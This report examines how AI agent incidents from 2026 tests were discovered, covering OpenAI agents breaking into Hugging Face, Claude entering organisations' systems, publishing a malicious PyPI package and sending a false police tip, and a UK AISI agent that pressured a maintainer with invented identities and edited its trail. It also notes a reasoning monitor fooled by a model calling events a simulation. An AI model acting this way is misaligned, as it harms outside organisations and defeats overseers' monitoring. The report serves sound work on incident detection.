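In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions against real organisations while companies and a government institute were testing or training them. Ordinary users couldn't have reported most of these actions because they had no access to the systems involved.

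| Incident | Began | Who noticed first | Time taken | Did a public report help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Up to 5 days | Probably, in tracing it to OpenAI |
| Claude's access to three organisations' systems | April, for the earliest | Anthropic | About 3 months | Yes, by prompting a search |
| A fourth, similar Claude incident | January | Anthropic | About 7 months | Indirectly |
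| Agents' actions in UK government tests | 25 July | Probably an outside programmer | Up to 3 days | No |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | No |

The table gives the first discovery of each incident, but OpenAI had earlier signs that its agents were misbehaving. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test. The on-call responders advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led them to discover that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, added restrictions, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began four days later.

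OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its monitoring had worked at least twice, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood what the agents were doing. The close calls near Washington followed much the same pattern, though over years instead of weeks. The number of alerts that monitoring produces may be part of the difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have to check these alerts, and that this work will be hard to manage as AI systems grow.

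Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face noticed it when AI software that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about other activity by its agents. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI's logs could add the attacker's identity to what Hugging Face knew about the attack.

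The public post probably made the connection easier, because OpenAI already knew about a break-in when it found the credentials. But the post didn't start the investigation, and without the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's description.

Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that Hugging Face's use of AI for defence may have made detection easier, and raises the question of who else was affected. Anthropic's own tests soon provided a partial answer.

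### One disclosure leads to four more incidents

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure prompted Anthropic to start a review on 23 July of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

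The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search all the runs and something specific to look for. The European reports of blood clots had done much the same for American doctors in 2021.

Anthropic reported in September that even this search had missed an incident, because its first review overlooked a set of runs. Staff came across the runs in August while gathering material for an investigation by METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems. They found a fourth incident, from January, before the outside investigation had properly begun.

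Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing other Claude models and may have shared some of their mistakes about what was harmful.

In one of the four incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems detected the package and removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. But Anthropic didn't learn that Claude had made the package until the July review.

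### A suspicious programmer and a spam folder

People outside the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw only part of what its test agents were doing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused the code.

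The agent responded to a public challenge by editing its earlier activity, so someone must have been suspicious before AISI stopped the runs. That person had no obvious way to know that the contributor was an AI agent in a government test. If they had reported it to a public incident database, they might well have described a human attacker, and editors could reasonably have rejected the report.

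AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and says such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took much longer to discover. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July. It filled in a form on the department's site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so homicide detectives never received it.

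Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, so a legal deadline of 15 days from discovery would have made no difference. Of the 81 days before the police knew, 72 passed before Anthropic itself knew. The police could hardly have found out for themselves, because a vague false tip from a model looks much like one from a person.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others, including the visa applications its model had filed since May. It said the incidents it had identified had minimal real-world impact. A spam filter helped limit the impact of the police case.

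### Where the known cases come from

None of these discoveries began with a public incident database. GovAI similarly says that, in general, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and from AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and it relies on similar sources. Eighteen cases came from the compilers' own tests of models' abilities, 21 from documents Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The compilers believe most of the 24 cases from Anthropic and OpenAI happened during real use, so developers do find failures outside tests.

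The catalogue is weak evidence that public reports contain nothing useful. Its compilers included only published cases with enough detail to assess, which favours companies' own accounts over screenshots. By contrast, the study of posts on X found hundreds of possible cases. The compilers say that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 of theirs, but this offers limited reassurance because, as they acknowledge, a case that nobody caught couldn't have entered the catalogue.

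Better monitoring is the main remedy for failures during internal tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identified inadequate monitoring as the common failure in the summer's incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The article also mentions a similar incident at Meta.

But monitors make mistakes too. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its first three incidents. The monitors that can block an action in progress did so reliably. The kind that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the events were only a simulation. PyPI's security system, which had no access to that reasoning, removed the package within about an hour.

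### What developers can't see

Developers can read the logs of their own services, compare millions of conversations and find the cause of a failure by reproducing it. Outsiders usually see only one result, but they see what happens after the conversation ends. A log may show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but only the patient or a doctor knows whether anyone took it.

People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in AI cloud services, which suggests that companies miss a good deal even on systems they run themselves. The figure shouldn't be read as the share that the public discovered, because "people" could include a company's own engineers, and business customers who pay for a cloud service have more reason to complain than someone who gets a poor answer from a free chatbot. It also excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

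Sidhu and colleagues add that the companies providing or using a system may be unable to detect widely spread harms, and that discovering these harms depends entirely on the people affected. But those people often can't recognise the harm either, as when a job applicant sees only a rejection.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers have difficulty observing incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would receive no alert, and there might be no operator willing to report it.

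The first warning would probably come from victims, who might see only that their computers had stopped working properly. In the waiting-time formula, they would have a high chance of noticing a problem but a low chance of recognising it as an AI incident. A database that accepts reports only when an AI system is identifiable would probably exclude many of their reports.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain of AI products. That could include the companies that build agents from open models, rent out the computers those agents run on, or use the agents in their business. Each might see a different part of an incident. For example, a hosting company might notice strange traffic from a customer's machine while a bank sees failed logins.

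Someone would still have to connect the two reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to do this because both had records of the same credentials. Hugging Face had also recorded the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. A victim's report should therefore include exact times, account names and network addresses where possible, even if the victim does not know that an AI was involved. These details are often too sensitive for a public database, so the database could publish a summary and keep the rest for investigators.
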